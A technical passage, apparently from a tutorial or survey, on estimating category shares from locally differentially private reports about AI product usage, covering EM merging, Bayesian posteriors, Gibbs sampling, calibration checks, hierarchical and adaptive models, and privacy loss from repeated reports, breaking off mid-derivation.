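With many categories and few reports, maximum likelihood can fit the noise as well as the signal. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting EM-based Estimation for Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, try to prevent this by estimating fewer shares. Their method merges categories whose estimated shares are within about two standard errors of zero, gives the merged categories equal shares, and runs the update again. It stops when further merging no longer improves a standard measure of the trade-off between fit and complexity.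 Penalising the total size of the estimates, a common remedy for overfitting, has no effect here because the shares always add up to 1.

In tests on San Francisco payroll records with 60 categories and US tax records with 300, merging reduced the absolute error, averaged over all categories, by 10–30% compared with the ordinary update. Merging also saved time. With local hashing on the tax data at ε = 0.75, the ordinary update took over four hours and the merging version took 47 minutes.

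Merging works well when the small categories are about the same size, but it can hide the difference between a category with no users and one with a few. A developer interested mainly in one rare kind of request may be better off without merging, even though the average error would be higher.

Estimates for the most common categories may need no repair. Ye and colleagues found that, at ε = 2, the raw unbiased estimates were the most accurate for the top 10% of categories. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019) recommends different repairs for different tasks. For the most frequent values, it recommends adding the same constant to every share. Under plain randomised response that constant is zero, so the raw estimates don't change.

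### When more reports are not enough

An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the true shares as the number of reports grows. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi show that the iterative Bayesian update is not always consistent, contrary to a claim in a 2001 paper, and they prove which conditions are sufficient. The main one is that any two different sets of true shares must lead to different expected proportions of reports. For K categories, this means the channel matrix must have K linearly independent columns, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Plain randomised response and basic RAPPOR meet the conditions.

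Their counterexample uses locations in San Francisco. The true locations fall in 25 grid cells, but the reported locations can fall in only 16. The channel matrix therefore has too few columns, so several maps of the population fit the reports equally well, even with unlimited data. The update returns one of them, depending on where it starts. A similar problem would arise if a device randomised "health" and "information" in exactly the same way. The analyst could estimate their combined share but not how it splits between them.

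Inverting the matrix can give poor estimates even when an inverse exists. Some systems protect numbers with noise that favours nearby values, so that a true age of 40 is more likely to become 42 than 70. Such noise can provide metric privacy, a guarantee that is weaker for values that are far apart. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi tested it on ages from 0 to 99. In one setting, inversion with either zero-and-rescale or projection needed about 3.2 million reports to match the accuracy that the update reached with 1,000. Neighbouring ages produce almost the same reports, so inversion has to magnify the tiny differences between them, along with the noise. With plain randomised response on the same ages, the methods differed little. A developer collecting noisy ages or daily request counts could therefore gain much more from the update under metric privacy than under randomised response.

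## Computing a posterior over the shares

The maximum-likelihood estimate of 0% for health in the survey of 2,000 people came with no measure of uncertainty. To get a posterior distribution, the analyst models how the reports were generated, including the true categories that the collector never sees, and then applies Bayes' rule.

### The model

The model has three random steps.

1. The shares θ come from a prior, usually a Dirichlet distribution. Its density is proportional to the product of the terms θᵢ^(αᵢ−1), where the analyst chooses the positive numbers αᵢ.
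2. Each user has a true category, which is i with probability θᵢ.
3. The user's device sends a report, which is j with probability Cᵢⱼ, the matching cell of the channel matrix.

If every αᵢ is 1, the prior is flat, meaning that all valid sets of shares are equally plausible beforehand. In general, the αᵢ work like counts of imaginary direct answers. Their total determines the prior's weight, and αᵢ divided by the total is the share the analyst expects for category i.

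There are two common ways to compute the posterior. They give the same answer and differ in how they treat the unseen true categories.

### Summing out the true categories

The first method adds up the probability of a report over all the true categories that could have produced it. Under K-category randomised response, a device reports j with probability q + (p − q)θⱼ. If nⱼ is the number of reports of category j, multiplying over all users gives

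$$p(\theta\mid\text{reports})\propto\prod_{j=1}^{K}\theta_j^{\alpha_j-1}\,\bigl(q+(p-q)\theta_j\bigr)^{n_j}.$$

The individual users have dropped out of this formula and only K counts remain, so 100,000 reports take no longer to analyse than 2,000.

With a flat prior, this posterior is easy to sample from. The report probabilities rⱼ = q + (p − q)θⱼ follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters nⱼ + 1, except that none can be below q. A program can draw from the ordinary Dirichlet distribution, discard every draw in which some rⱼ is below q, and convert the rest into shares. For the survey of 2,000 people, about 31% of the draws remain, and they give health a posterior mean of about 2% and a 95% interval from 0 to about 5%. On a long list with dozens of unused categories, hardly any draws would be kept, and the analyst would need a general-purpose sampler.

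*Locally Differentially Private Bayesian Inference* (Kulkarni, Jälkö and colleagues, 2021) sums out the true categories for optimised unary encoding, where each report is a string of bits. Its formula for the likelihood of a string simplifies to a constant times 1 + (e^ε − 1)S, where S is the total share of the categories marked with a 1. With K categories there are 2^K possible strings, so when K is large few users send the same one, and the computation grows with the number of users.

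### A survey of twenty people

Suppose 20 people answer a yes-or-no question using the coin rule, with p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and four of them say "yes". Even if everyone's true answer were "no", the coins would produce five yeses on average. Inversion therefore gives an estimated share of (0.20 − 0.25)/0.5, or −10%, while maximum likelihood gives 0%.

Each person says "yes" with probability r = 0.25 + 0.5θ. A flat prior on θ makes r equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the likelihood of four yeses and sixteen noes is proportional to r⁴(1 − r)¹⁶. If r could take any value from 0 to 1, its posterior would be a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with two categories) with parameters 5 and 17. The coin rule excludes values below 0.25, which make up 63% of that distribution, and values above 0.75, which make up almost none of it. What remains, rescaled to add up to one,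 is a truncated Beta distribution. Its mean is

$$\frac{\int_{0.25}^{0.75} r\cdot r^4(1-r)^{16}\,dr}{\int_{0.25}^{0.75} r^4(1-r)^{16}\,dr}\approx 0.320,$$

so the posterior mean of θ is (0.320 − 0.25)/0.5, or about 14%.

The posterior density is highest at θ = 0 and falls steadily as θ increases. The shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability runs from 0 to 37%. Many programs instead cut 2.5% of the probability from each end, which here gives an interval from 0.5% to 43%. This method is a poor choice for a share near zero because it excludes the most plausible value.

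The interval is more useful than the 14% estimate. With twenty reports, we can conclude that it's very unlikely that most people have the trait (the posterior probability is about 1%), but we can hardly tell a share of 2% from one of 20%.

Statisticians worked this out for surveys long before local differential privacy became popular. *A common conjugate prior structure for several randomized response models* (2003) uses truncated Beta priors for Warner's design and three others. New answers change the prior's two Beta parameters but not its cut-off points, so the posterior is also a truncated Beta.

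### Drawing the true categories instead

The second method, Gibbs sampling, keeps the true categories in the model. In each round, it randomly draws a true category for each user given the current shares, then draws new shares given those categories. After many rounds, the shares it has drawn form a sample from the posterior.

In the survey of twenty people, suppose the current guess for θ is 20%. Someone who said "yes" then has the trait with probability 0.75 × 0.2/0.35, or 43%. For someone who said "no", the probability is 0.25 × 0.2/0.65, or 8%. The sampler might draw two people with the trait from the four yeses and one from the sixteen noes. With three people who have the trait and 17 who don't, it then draws a new θ from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 3 and 1 + 17. The new θ might be 13%, which becomes the guess for the next round.

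Nothing in the first draw distinguishes between users who sent the same report, so a program can handle them together. Let mᵢⱼ be the number of people who reported j and whose true category is i. For each report j, the sampler draws

$$(m_{1j},\dots,m_{Kj})\sim\text{Multinomial}(n_j;\ \gamma_{1j},\dots,\gamma_{Kj}),$$

and then it draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αᵢ + Σⱼmᵢⱼ. The γᵢⱼ are the probabilities from the expectation step of the iterative Bayesian update, but the sampler's random draws keep varying and so show the uncertainty. With five categories, each round draws 25 counts, whether there are 2,000 users or 100 million.

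Grouping the users saves a lot of computation. Aydın and Yıldırım (2024), in *Bayesian Frequency Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, describe the same two steps but draw each user's category separately. The computation needed to update the posterior after every new report then grows with the square of the number of users, which they consider prohibitive, so they use an approximate sampler. Grouping would help them less because their data collection changes the noise rule from one user to the next. With a fixed rule and a short list, the exact sampler needs little computation.

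The sampler's weakness is that successive draws resemble each other, because it draws each new set of shares using categories it has just drawn using the previous set. Eng, Awan and colleagues (2024) explain in *dapper*, the guide to a software package for analysing privatised data, that this gets worse as ε falls. The correlation between one draw and the next is roughly 1 − V₁/V₂, where V₁ is the variance θ would have if the true categories were known and V₂ is its actual posterior variance. For health in the running example, 100,000 reports carry about as much information as 980 direct answers, so the correlation is about 0.99 and the sampler needs around 200 rounds to produce the equivalent of one independent draw.

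Under K-category randomised response, the labels that devices pick uniformly at random carry no information about the shares, so the sampler only has to draw the number of genuine reports in each category. For category j, it draws this number from a binomial distribution with nⱼ trials and probability (p − q)θⱼ/(q + (p − q)θⱼ). It then adds each number to its αⱼ and draws the shares. For health, this shortcut cuts the 200 rounds to about 50.

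Nandram and Yu use a sampler of this kind in *Bayesian Analysis of Sparse Counts Under the Unrelated Question Design*, for a survey in which a die roll determines whether each student answers a question about cheating or a fairly harmless one. For each group of students using the same die rule, the sampler makes one binomial draw for how many of the yes answers were about cheating and another for how many of the no answers were.

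### How much the prior matters

With few reports, the prior can matter more than the data. The table compares three analysts. The first has a flat prior, and the second and third expect shares of 10% and 30%, each as firmly as if ten people had answered directly. All three analyse the survey of twenty people, then a larger one in which 600 of 2,000 people say "yes" and inversion gives an estimated share of 10%.

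| Prior | Posterior mean, 4 yeses in 20 | Posterior mean, 600 yeses in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| Expects 10% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Expects 30% | 19.5% | 10.6% |

If the true share is 10%, twenty of these reports carry only about as much information as two direct answers, so a prior equivalent to ten direct answers easily outweighs them. Two thousand reports carry about as much as 214 direct answers, and the three analysts nearly agree. Comparing the prior's weight with the effective sample size is a quick way to see which will dominate the posterior.

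A flat prior isn't always a cautious choice. On a list of 100 categories, it carries the weight of 100 imaginary answers spread evenly. At ε = 1, 100,000 reports under plain randomised response carry about as much information as 29 direct answers for a category with a 1% share. The prior therefore outweighs the 100,000 reports, and a category with a true share of 5% would get, on average, a posterior mean of roughly half that. Setting each αᵢ to 1/100 lowers the prior's total weight to one answer, but it also expresses a belief that a few categories dominate.

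Even on a short list, a flat prior keeps the estimates of empty categories away from zero. In the survey of 2,000, the posterior mean of 2% for health equals the true share only by luck. If the number of "health" reports had been exactly what noise alone would produce, the posterior mean would have been about 2.5%. An analyst who wants to know whether anybody uses a category should look at the whole posterior or at the raw inversion estimate.

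The prior can also include outside knowledge that a developer might have, such as direct answers from a few hundred paid volunteers or last year's estimates for the same product. Used properly, this knowledge can be as informative as thousands of noisy reports. If the volunteers differ from ordinary users, though, the prior should count them as fewer people than they are. Publishing the posterior under two or three priors lets readers see how much of the answer came from the reports. Nandram and Yu warn that even a uniform prior can influence the result when counts are small.

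### What the noise still hides

None of this computation costs any further privacy. Suppose g is any procedure, random or not, that takes a report and produces a result z. Then

$$\Pr[g(M(x))=z]=\sum_y \Pr[g(y)=z]\,\Pr[M(x)=y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[g(M(x'))=z],$$

because the guarantee already limits every term Pr[M(x) = y] in the sum. The same argument covers a calculation that combines many people's reports. An analyst can therefore rerun the sampler with new priors as often as they like. The argument fails if the analyst also uses the true data. A prior that a provider built from its raw chat logs could reveal something about the people in those logs, and it would need protection of its own.

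Gibbs sampling draws guesses at people's true categories in proportion to their probability, so it does not reveal which category anyone is actually in. Averaged over the posterior, each of the four people who said "yes" in the survey of twenty has a 29% chance of having the trait, and each of the others has a 6% chance. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) calls such figures "revealing probabilities" and identifies two papers from 1976 as the origin of their use as a measure of respondents' exposure.

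Collecting more reports does not make these probabilities approach 0 or 1. With millions of users in the running example, the analyst would know the shares almost exactly, but the probability that a person whose device reported "health" had asked about it would still be only 5.3%. The grouped sampler doesn't assign a category to any particular user.

Bayesian inference cannot restore information lost to the noise. At ε = 0 the posterior is identical to the prior. If devices randomise "health" and "information" identically, so that the reports reveal only their combined share, the sampler still produces a smooth distribution for each share. But the split between them comes entirely from the prior, and adding users will not change that. Plotting the prior next to the posterior would show this.

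When the reports distinguish all the categories, the posterior concentrates around the true shares as reports accumulate. Aydın and Yıldırım prove this for any prior whose density doesn't vary too much near the true shares, which includes a flat prior. Their proof covers their own adaptive collection, even though its reports are not independent.

### Results on simulated and real data

The clearest benefit of modelling the noise is intervals of realistic width. Eng and colleagues took 400 records of applicants to the University of California, Berkeley, and independently flipped each person's sex and admission result with probability 1/4 each. Admitted women made up 11.5% of the true records and 18.5% of the noisy ones. An analyst who treated the noisy records as real would get a 90% interval of about 15% to 22%, which misses the true figure. The model that included the noise gave a mean of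 11.1% and a 90% interval from 2.5% to 20.6%. This interval is wide for 400 people, but it accurately reflects how little information the noisy records contain.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether such intervals contain the true values as often as they should. For categorical data, they drew true shares for six categories from a flat prior, simulated 1,000 users with unary encoding and computed the posterior. Over 100 repetitions, they counted how often the 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% intervals contained the true shares. For a separate model of continuous, bell-shaped data, they used 5,000 users and 500 repetitions. They report good calibration even at their strictest privacy settings. The 100 repetitions for categorical data could reveal a serious error, but probably not a 95% interval that contained the true share only 93% of the time.

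This test draws the true shares from the same prior that the analysis uses, so the intervals have the right coverage on average over that prior, but not necessarily for every population. For example, if nobody belongs to a category, an interval that cuts 2.5% of the posterior from each end will never contain the true share of zero.

Kulkarni and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the posterior mean with that of a repaired point estimate. They fixed the true shares of three categories at 70%, 20% and 10%, set ε to 0.5 and ran 50 simulations at each sample size. The alternative was the unbiased estimate for unary encoding, repaired by projection. The posterior mean had 10–30% less error, mainly in small samples. (Their text calls the measure mean squared error, but the caption says root mean squared error, in which case the squared error fell by 19–51%.)

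The gain is believable, but it comes from a single distribution that suits the method. A flat prior pulls every share towards a third, which does limited harm when the smallest share is 10% and helps a lot when the noise is large. A population with several empty categories would be a harder test. Pinzón and colleagues compared their repairs over a much wider range of populations but did not include posterior means, so we can't tell from the two studies which method is more accurate on long lists.

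In another experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues used about 11,000 clicks on ten pages of the Hungarian news site. They compared the posterior from privatised reports with the posterior from the original clicks. The two were fairly close even under strong privacy, and the gap shrank as ε grew.

### Checking a sampler with simulated data

A faulty sampler still produces plausible-looking shares, and with real reports nobody knows the true shares. The analyst should therefore test the program on simulated users first.

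A single simulated survey isn't enough. A correct program will sometimes miss the true share through bad luck, and a program whose intervals are far too wide will nearly always contain it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose repeating the test many times with different true values. For the share of one category, it works like this:

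1. Draw a set of true shares from the prior.
2. Simulate the users' categories and their noisy reports.
3. Run the sampler on the reports and keep, say, 99 draws of the share.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the true share. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat with new shares and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar, so a histogram with 20 bars needs about 400 simulated surveys.

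The shape of the histogram helps to locate a fault. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a dip means they are too narrow. If the ranks lean towards the high end, the sampler's draws are too low. Spikes at both ends suggest the draws are too similar, which is likely with a Gibbs sampler at small ε. Keeping only every hundredth draw or so fixes this.

The standard version of this test cannot detect a program that ignores the reports and returns draws from the prior, because that program would also produce a flat histogram. The mistake is hard to notice by eye in privatised data, since at small ε even a correct posterior looks much like the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the analyst can detect this fault by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood.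 Here the analyst would calculate how probable the simulated reports are under the true shares and under each of the 99 draws, then rank those probabilities in the same way.

Passing the test shows that the program solves the model correctly, but the model may still describe the real devices inaccurately. If the analyst enters the same wrong ε in both the simulation and the sampler, the histogram will still be flat.

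A posterior predictive check can catch some of these errors. The analyst draws shares from the posterior, simulates new reports from them, and checks whether the real counts would be unusual among the simulated ones. Suppose 400 of 2,000 people say "yes" under the coin rule. The coins alone should produce about 500 yeses, give or take 20, so a count of 400 is almost impossible at any valid share. The sampler would still put the share below about 1% with 95% probability. Nearly every simulated count would be far above 400, so the analyst should find out what the devices were actually doing before publishing anything.

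## Models for trends, groups and adaptive collection

The posterior in the previous section describes a single population with fixed shares. A developer may also want to know whether health questions are becoming more common, which countries they come from, or whether new users ask them more often. For this, the analyst replaces the fixed shares with a model of how shares vary. The devices report as before, so with K-category randomised response the analyst can still sum out the true categories and work with counts.

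### Shares that change from week to week

Suppose that 100,000 new users report each week, with five categories and ε = 1 as in the running example. Let y_w be the number of "health" reports in week w, N_w the total number of reports and θ_w the true share. A simple model is

$$y_w\sim\text{Binomial}\bigl(N_w,\;q+(p-q)\theta_w\bigr),$$

$$\ln\frac{\theta_w}{1-\theta_w}=\ln\frac{\theta_{w-1}}{1-\theta_{w-1}}+u_w,\qquad u_w\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2).$$

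The first line is the reporting rule. The second lets the share drift from week to week, and using log-odds keeps it between 0 and 100%. The parameter τ controls how fast the share drifts. At τ = 0.05, a 2% share typically moves by about 0.1 percentage points a week. The analyst needs priors for τ and for the first week's share. A normal prior on the first week's log-odds, with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, puts that share between about 0.25% and 12% with 95% probability. A year of data is only 52 counts, so a general-purpose sampler can fit the model quickly.

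Using only one week's reports gives a standard error of 0.45 points. If τ is 0.05, adding the earlier weeks reduces the error for the latest week to about 0.20 points, which would otherwise require five times as many reports. Estimates for weeks in the middle of a long series also use data from later weeks, which reduces their error to about 0.15 points.

However, smoothing makes the model slow to respond to sudden changes. If an outbreak doubled the share from 2% to 4% overnight, the model with τ = 0.05 would estimate about 2.4% in the first week and take three or four weeks to get halfway to the new level. The unsmoothed estimate would be about 4% straight away, give or take 0.45 points, so the analyst should plot both estimates.

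The early data provide little information about τ. Over ten weeks, a share with τ = 0.05 typically drifts by about 0.3 points, which is less than the error in a single week's estimate. The prior on τ therefore largely determines how smooth the early part of the curve looks. These figures assume new users every week, because repeated reports from one person add to that person's privacy loss.

### Countries and products

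A hierarchical prior shares information between countries, as the drift equation does between weeks. Each country has its own share, and the model treats the log-odds of these shares as draws from a common normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ it estimates from the reports. A country with few reports then gets an estimate close to the overall average. The same prior works for products, and a model can include separate terms for country, product and week.

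The more reports a country has, the more weight its own data get. Suppose the average health share is 2% and σ is 0.25, so that countries typically differ from the average by about half a percentage point. With 100,000 reports, a country's own data get about 55% of the weight and the average gets the rest. With 2,000 reports, the standard error is over 3 percentage points, and the country's own data get about 2% of the weight.

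The small country's interval would be narrow, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, but nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption that countries are similar. If 6% of its users really asked about health, the model would still typically estimate just over 2%. Hierarchical estimates are useful for reducing noise in a ranking of countries, but they are poor at identifying a small country that differs from the rest.

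All this assumes that the collector knows each user's country. If the country is itself sensitive, the device has to randomise it too and split the privacy allowance between the two answers.

### Counts per user

Some questions concern how often each person does something, such as how many health questions a user asks in a week. Schein, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Private Bayesian Inference for Count Models*, have each device add a random whole number to its true count. The noise takes the value t with probability

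$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\alpha^{|t|}.$$

Their guarantee is weaker than local differential privacy. It limits the likelihood ratio to e^ε only for records that differ by at most a chosen number of events, D, and it requires α = e^(−ε/D). With D = 3 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.2. A report then gives little evidence of whether someone asked three health questions or none, but the limit on the likelihood ratio between thirty questions and none is about 22,000. Protecting every count up to 50 at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 71.

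The average is easy to estimate because the noise averages to zero. With 100,000 users and D = 3, the noise adds an error of only about 0.013 questions per user. Estimating how usage varies between people, or which kinds of request occur together, requires a model of the hidden counts.

Schein and colleagues use Poisson factorisation, a family of models that explain a large table of counts through a few shared patterns, such as topics in a set of documents. They show that the noise added for privacy has the same distribution as the difference between two Poisson counts with random rates. Their method can therefore draw a plausible true count behind each noisy one, then run an ordinary topic-model sampler on these counts. The family includes models for trends and nested groups, but the paper's two case studies were on topics and social networks.

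Schein and colleagues tested the method on emails from the energy company Enron, using the word counts of 10,000 emails and the number of messages between 161 people. It reconstructed the true word counts almost as accurately as a model fitted to the real data, while a model that ignored the noise did much worse. On the message data, it often beat even the model fitted to the true counts. Their explanation is that allowing for noise makes a model less prone to overfitting.

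These tests gave weak privacy for whole emails. The strictest setting had ε = 1 for a difference of one word. Two 50-word emails with no words in common differ by 100 words, so ε for that pair is 100. The results show that modelling the noise helps, but they don't show that topic models would work on strongly protected prompts.

### Relating one privatised answer to another

Noise makes relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose half of an AI company's users were new, and the company wanted to know whether they were more likely than existing users to ask about health. If each device flipped each of the two answers independently with probability 1/4, as Eng and colleagues did with the Berkeley admissions records, a true gap of 20 percentage points would look like a gap of 5 points.

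The analyst can correct for this by treating each pair of answers as one of four categories and estimating their shares with the earlier methods. The number of reports needed depends heavily on how the device randomises the pair. Each flip allows a likelihood ratio of 3, so the pair has ε = 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. If the device applied four-category randomised response to the pair at the same ε, it would send the true pair 75% of the time instead of 56%. Measuring a weak association between two evenly split traits would then take only about a seventh as many reports. But someone who already knows one of the answers could learn more about the other, because the limit on the likelihood ratio for a single answer rises from 3 to 9.

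Kulkarni and colleagues describe two ways to fit a regression to numerical data. In the first, each device calculates the products that a linear regression needs, such as each predictor multiplied by the outcome, adds normally distributed noise and sends the results. The collector adds up the reports, and the model accounts for the total noise. In the second, each device adds noise to the values themselves, and the analyst sums or integrates over the possible true values.

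The first approach reduces everyone's data to a few totals, so computation barely grows with the number of users, but the collector has to choose the regression in advance. The second lets the analyst decide later what to study, but it works only if the integral over the true values is practical to compute. Kulkarni and colleagues give conditions under which it is.

Regressions with many predictors are difficult under local noise because each device has to protect many products of variables. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the noise on each product need not grow with the number of predictors if every device limits the overall size of its data. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small constant δ to the usual bound. Even so, local noise on a total is larger than central noise by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of users, or about 300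 for 100,000 people.

### Imputing the hidden records

Summing out the true values becomes impractical when each record has many fields or when the only data are noisy totals. Ju, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation MCMC for Bayesian Inference from Privatized Data*, give a general method for such cases. The sampler starts with a made-up set of records and repeats these steps:

1. For each person in turn, draw a replacement record from the model, using the current parameters and ignoring the privatised data.
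2. Calculate how probable the privatised data would be with the replacement and with the old record. Accept the replacement with a probability equal to the ratio of the first to the second, or always if the ratio is above 1.
3. After going through everyone, draw new parameters as if the made-up records were real.

With local reports, the ratio in the second step depends only on that person's report. For example, suppose someone said "yes" under the coin rule and the current guess for the share is 20%. If the made-up record is "no", the sampler proposes "yes" with probability 0.2 and always accepts it. If the record is "yes", the sampler proposes "no" with probability 0.8 and accepts it a third of the time. In the long run the record is "yes" 43% of the time, which matches the probability from Bayes' rule in the previous section.

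The privacy guarantee means that changing one record can't change the probability of the privatised data by more than a factor of e^ε, so the sampler's acceptance probability is never below e^(−ε), which is about 37% at ε = 1. The sampler can still progress slowly when its acceptance rate is high because, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge, the made-up records and the parameters can limit how far each other move. The same problem slowed Gibbs sampling at small ε.

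Ju and colleagues tested the method on central noise, including noisy tables of counts from 100 simulated people in five classes. The 90% intervals contained the true share of the largest class, 44.6%, in only 36 of 100 runs at ε = 0.1, and in 89 at ε = 3. They say the low coverage at ε = 0.1 probably arose because the prior was centred on 20% and the noisy data were too weak to move it. A hierarchical model can go wrong in the same way for an unusual country.

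Eng and colleagues' R package dapper runs this method. The analyst supplies code to simulate a record, draw parameters from a complete set of records, and calculate the probability of the privatised data. The Berkeley example is a convenient demonstration for local reports, but the package isn't really necessary for it because its 400 noisy records reduce to four counts. The package is more useful for records with many related fields.

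### Faster and broader methods

Researchers have since developed alternatives, mostly for noisy central statistics. Xiong and Ju (2025), in *SOMA*, present a sampler meant to reject fewer proposals. It draws one new record and compares the results of replacing each existing record with it. It then picks one swap, favouring those that fit the noisy data well, and accepts or rejects it. They prove that the chance of accepting a swap is at least as high as when the sampler picks the record to replace at random. Their tests used up to 100 records and included a regression on privatised data.

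SOMA assumes that the records are interchangeable, which is true when the analyst sees only a noisy total. With local reports, each hidden record belongs to a particular report, so only records with the same report value are interchangeable. The grouped Gibbs sampler already uses this for categorical data.

*Large-Sample Bayesian Approximations for Privatized Data* (Awan, Chen and Molinari, 2026) presents a method that works from published totals without imputing individual records. It draws a plausible true total from the noise distribution around the published total, discarding impossible values, and then draws the parameters using a standard large-sample approximation. The draws are independent, so the method avoids a slow-mixing Markov chain.

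Awan and colleagues tested the method on a regression with 1,000 simulated people. Its 95% intervals contained the true slope 95.9% of the time, and it produced about 3,800 times as many effectively independent draws per second as the method of Ju and colleagues. The older method's intervals contained the slope only 26% of the time, but Awan and colleagues ran it with a normal model that didn't match the simulated data, so the result is weak evidence against the method itself.

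They also added noise to US survey data on homeownership, covering 334 million people in 3,222 counties. A regression that ignored the noise found a statistically significant effect of unemployment that was absent from the original data. The new method found no significant effect, but its 95% intervals were very conservative, containing the true values at least 99.8% of the time in simulations based on the same survey.

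The proof behind this approximation requires noise that doesn't grow with the number of people. Central noise meets this condition. Its standard deviation for a count of health users at ε = 1 is about 1.4 people, whether there are a thousand users or a million. Local noise is equivalent to about 444 people in the running example and grows with the square root of the number of users, so the proof doesn't apply.

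All these methods need a formula for some part of the model. *Simulation-based Bayesian Inference from Privacy Protected Data* (2023) deals with cases where the analyst couldn't calculate the probability of the true data even if they had it. An example might be a simulation of how a new use of AI spreads between colleagues. The analyst can still simulate people and add the privacy noise, then look for parameters that give results similar to the published ones. The paper is about noisy query results, but its method could work with local reports if the analyst simulates each device's noise.

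### Using earlier reports to design later ones

The methods so far use a fixed reporting rule. AdOBEst-LDP, a system by Aydın and Yıldırım, changes the rule during collection. It uses the reports already received to shortlist common categories, and the next device concentrates its answer on those.

Suppose there are 20 categories and the shortlist contains three. If the user's true category is on the shortlist, the device adds one of the other 17 at random and applies randomised response to the four categories. If the true category is not on the shortlist, the device first randomises it among the 17. It then adds the result to the shortlist and applies randomised response to the four, treating that result as the true answer. The two stages use different amounts of noise, which Aydın and Yıldırım set so that the whole procedure satisfies the chosen ε.

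At ε = 1, with the suggested split between the stages, users send their true answer 45% of the time if their category is on the shortlist and 2.9% of the time if it is not. Under plain randomised response with 20 categories and the same ε, all users send their true answer 12.5% of the time.

To choose the shortlist, the system draws one set of shares from the current posterior and ranks the categories by their share in that draw. It then compares shortlists of the top one, top two and so on, using a measure such as the expected proportion of true answers. Using a random draw instead of the best estimate keeps the system trying alternatives, so an unlucky start is less likely to leave it stuck with the wrong shortlist. Aydın and Yıldırım report that this method is more accurate than non-adaptive collection across a range of privacy levels and distributions. In their calculations with 20 categories,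 the advantage over plain randomised response is larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 5.

Adaptive collection suits a developer who wants precise figures for the main uses of a product, but it would make the search for rare misuse even harder. With the three-category shortlist, and nearly all users in shortlisted categories, the variance formula implies that a shortlisted category with a 30% share needs about a quarter as many reports as under plain randomised response, while a rare category off the shortlist needs more than four times as many. Unary encoding works better than plain randomised response for a list this long, and compared with it, the 30% category still needs about two-thirds as many reports.

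It also complicates the client software, because each device has to fetch the current shortlist before it randomises anything. The privacy guarantee holds for any shortlist, even one that a dishonest server chose, but only if the device computes the noise levels itself. The collector must also record which shortlist each report used, because each shortlist has its own channel matrix.

Aydın and Yıldırım update the shortlist after every report, which would be impractical with millions of phones reporting at once. A nightly update seems more realistic and would simplify the analysis, because all reports that name the same category under the same shortlist can go into one count. A month of collection with 20 categories would then leave at most about 600 counts, few enough for an exact sampler.

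## Dependent reports and missing users

Most of the calculations so far assume that each person sends one independent report, an assumption that Pinzón and colleagues state explicitly. Logs from AI systems rarely fit it. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year of records from a cloud platform for running language models, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. That is an average of about 19,400 requests each, although most users sent relatively few. The heaviest users may be automated applications, proxies or agents. When a user sent another request to the same model, it arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time, faster than anyone can type.

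Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, found that requests were even more concentrated at Alibaba's cloud service. For one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and for a reasoning model, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half. A client can be a person or an application with many users.

If every request produces a report, heavy users lose most of their privacy, and the estimated shares are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent reports.

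### What repeated reports reveal

Suppose a device sends m reports and draws new noise for each. Each report's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε when the true value behind it changes, and the probability of the whole series is the product of these. For any two histories x and x′,

$$\Pr[y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x]\le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x'].$$

The privacy guarantee for a series of m reports, each at ε, is mε. A user who sends a daily report at ε = 1 has a guarantee of 30 after 30 days, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about ten trillion.

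The actual shift is smaller but still large if the user has a stable habit. In the running example, someone who always asks about health would send "health" about 12 times in 30 days and each other category four or five times. Each report by which "health" leads "writing" multiplies the collector's odds of "health" against "writing" by 2.72. A lead of 7.7 multiplies them by about 2,100, which raises them from 2:35 to above 100:1. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives a more extreme example with the coin rule. If a person says "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 in a trillion trillion.

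A more careful calculation can lower the total ε when each report's ε is small. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Liu and Sun, 2022) quotes a standard bound that allows a small failure probability δ. For 100 reports at ε = 0.1, with δ of one in a million, the bound gives a total of 6.3 instead of 10. At ε = 1 it doesn't lower the total.

*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues, 2022) proves that if each new report has a privacy loss of more than some α, however small, the privacy loss of the whole series exceeds any chosen ε after ε/α reports. Collection that continues indefinitely must therefore either stop being informative or offer a weaker guarantee, whatever rule it uses.

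### What correlation does to the error

Let X₁ and X₂ record whether two requests from the same source are about health (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let Y₁ and Y₂ record whether the reports say "health". The device draws separate noise for each report, so the reports are related only through the true categories:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=(p-q)^2\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

Dividing by the variance of a report, φ(1 − φ), gives the correlation:

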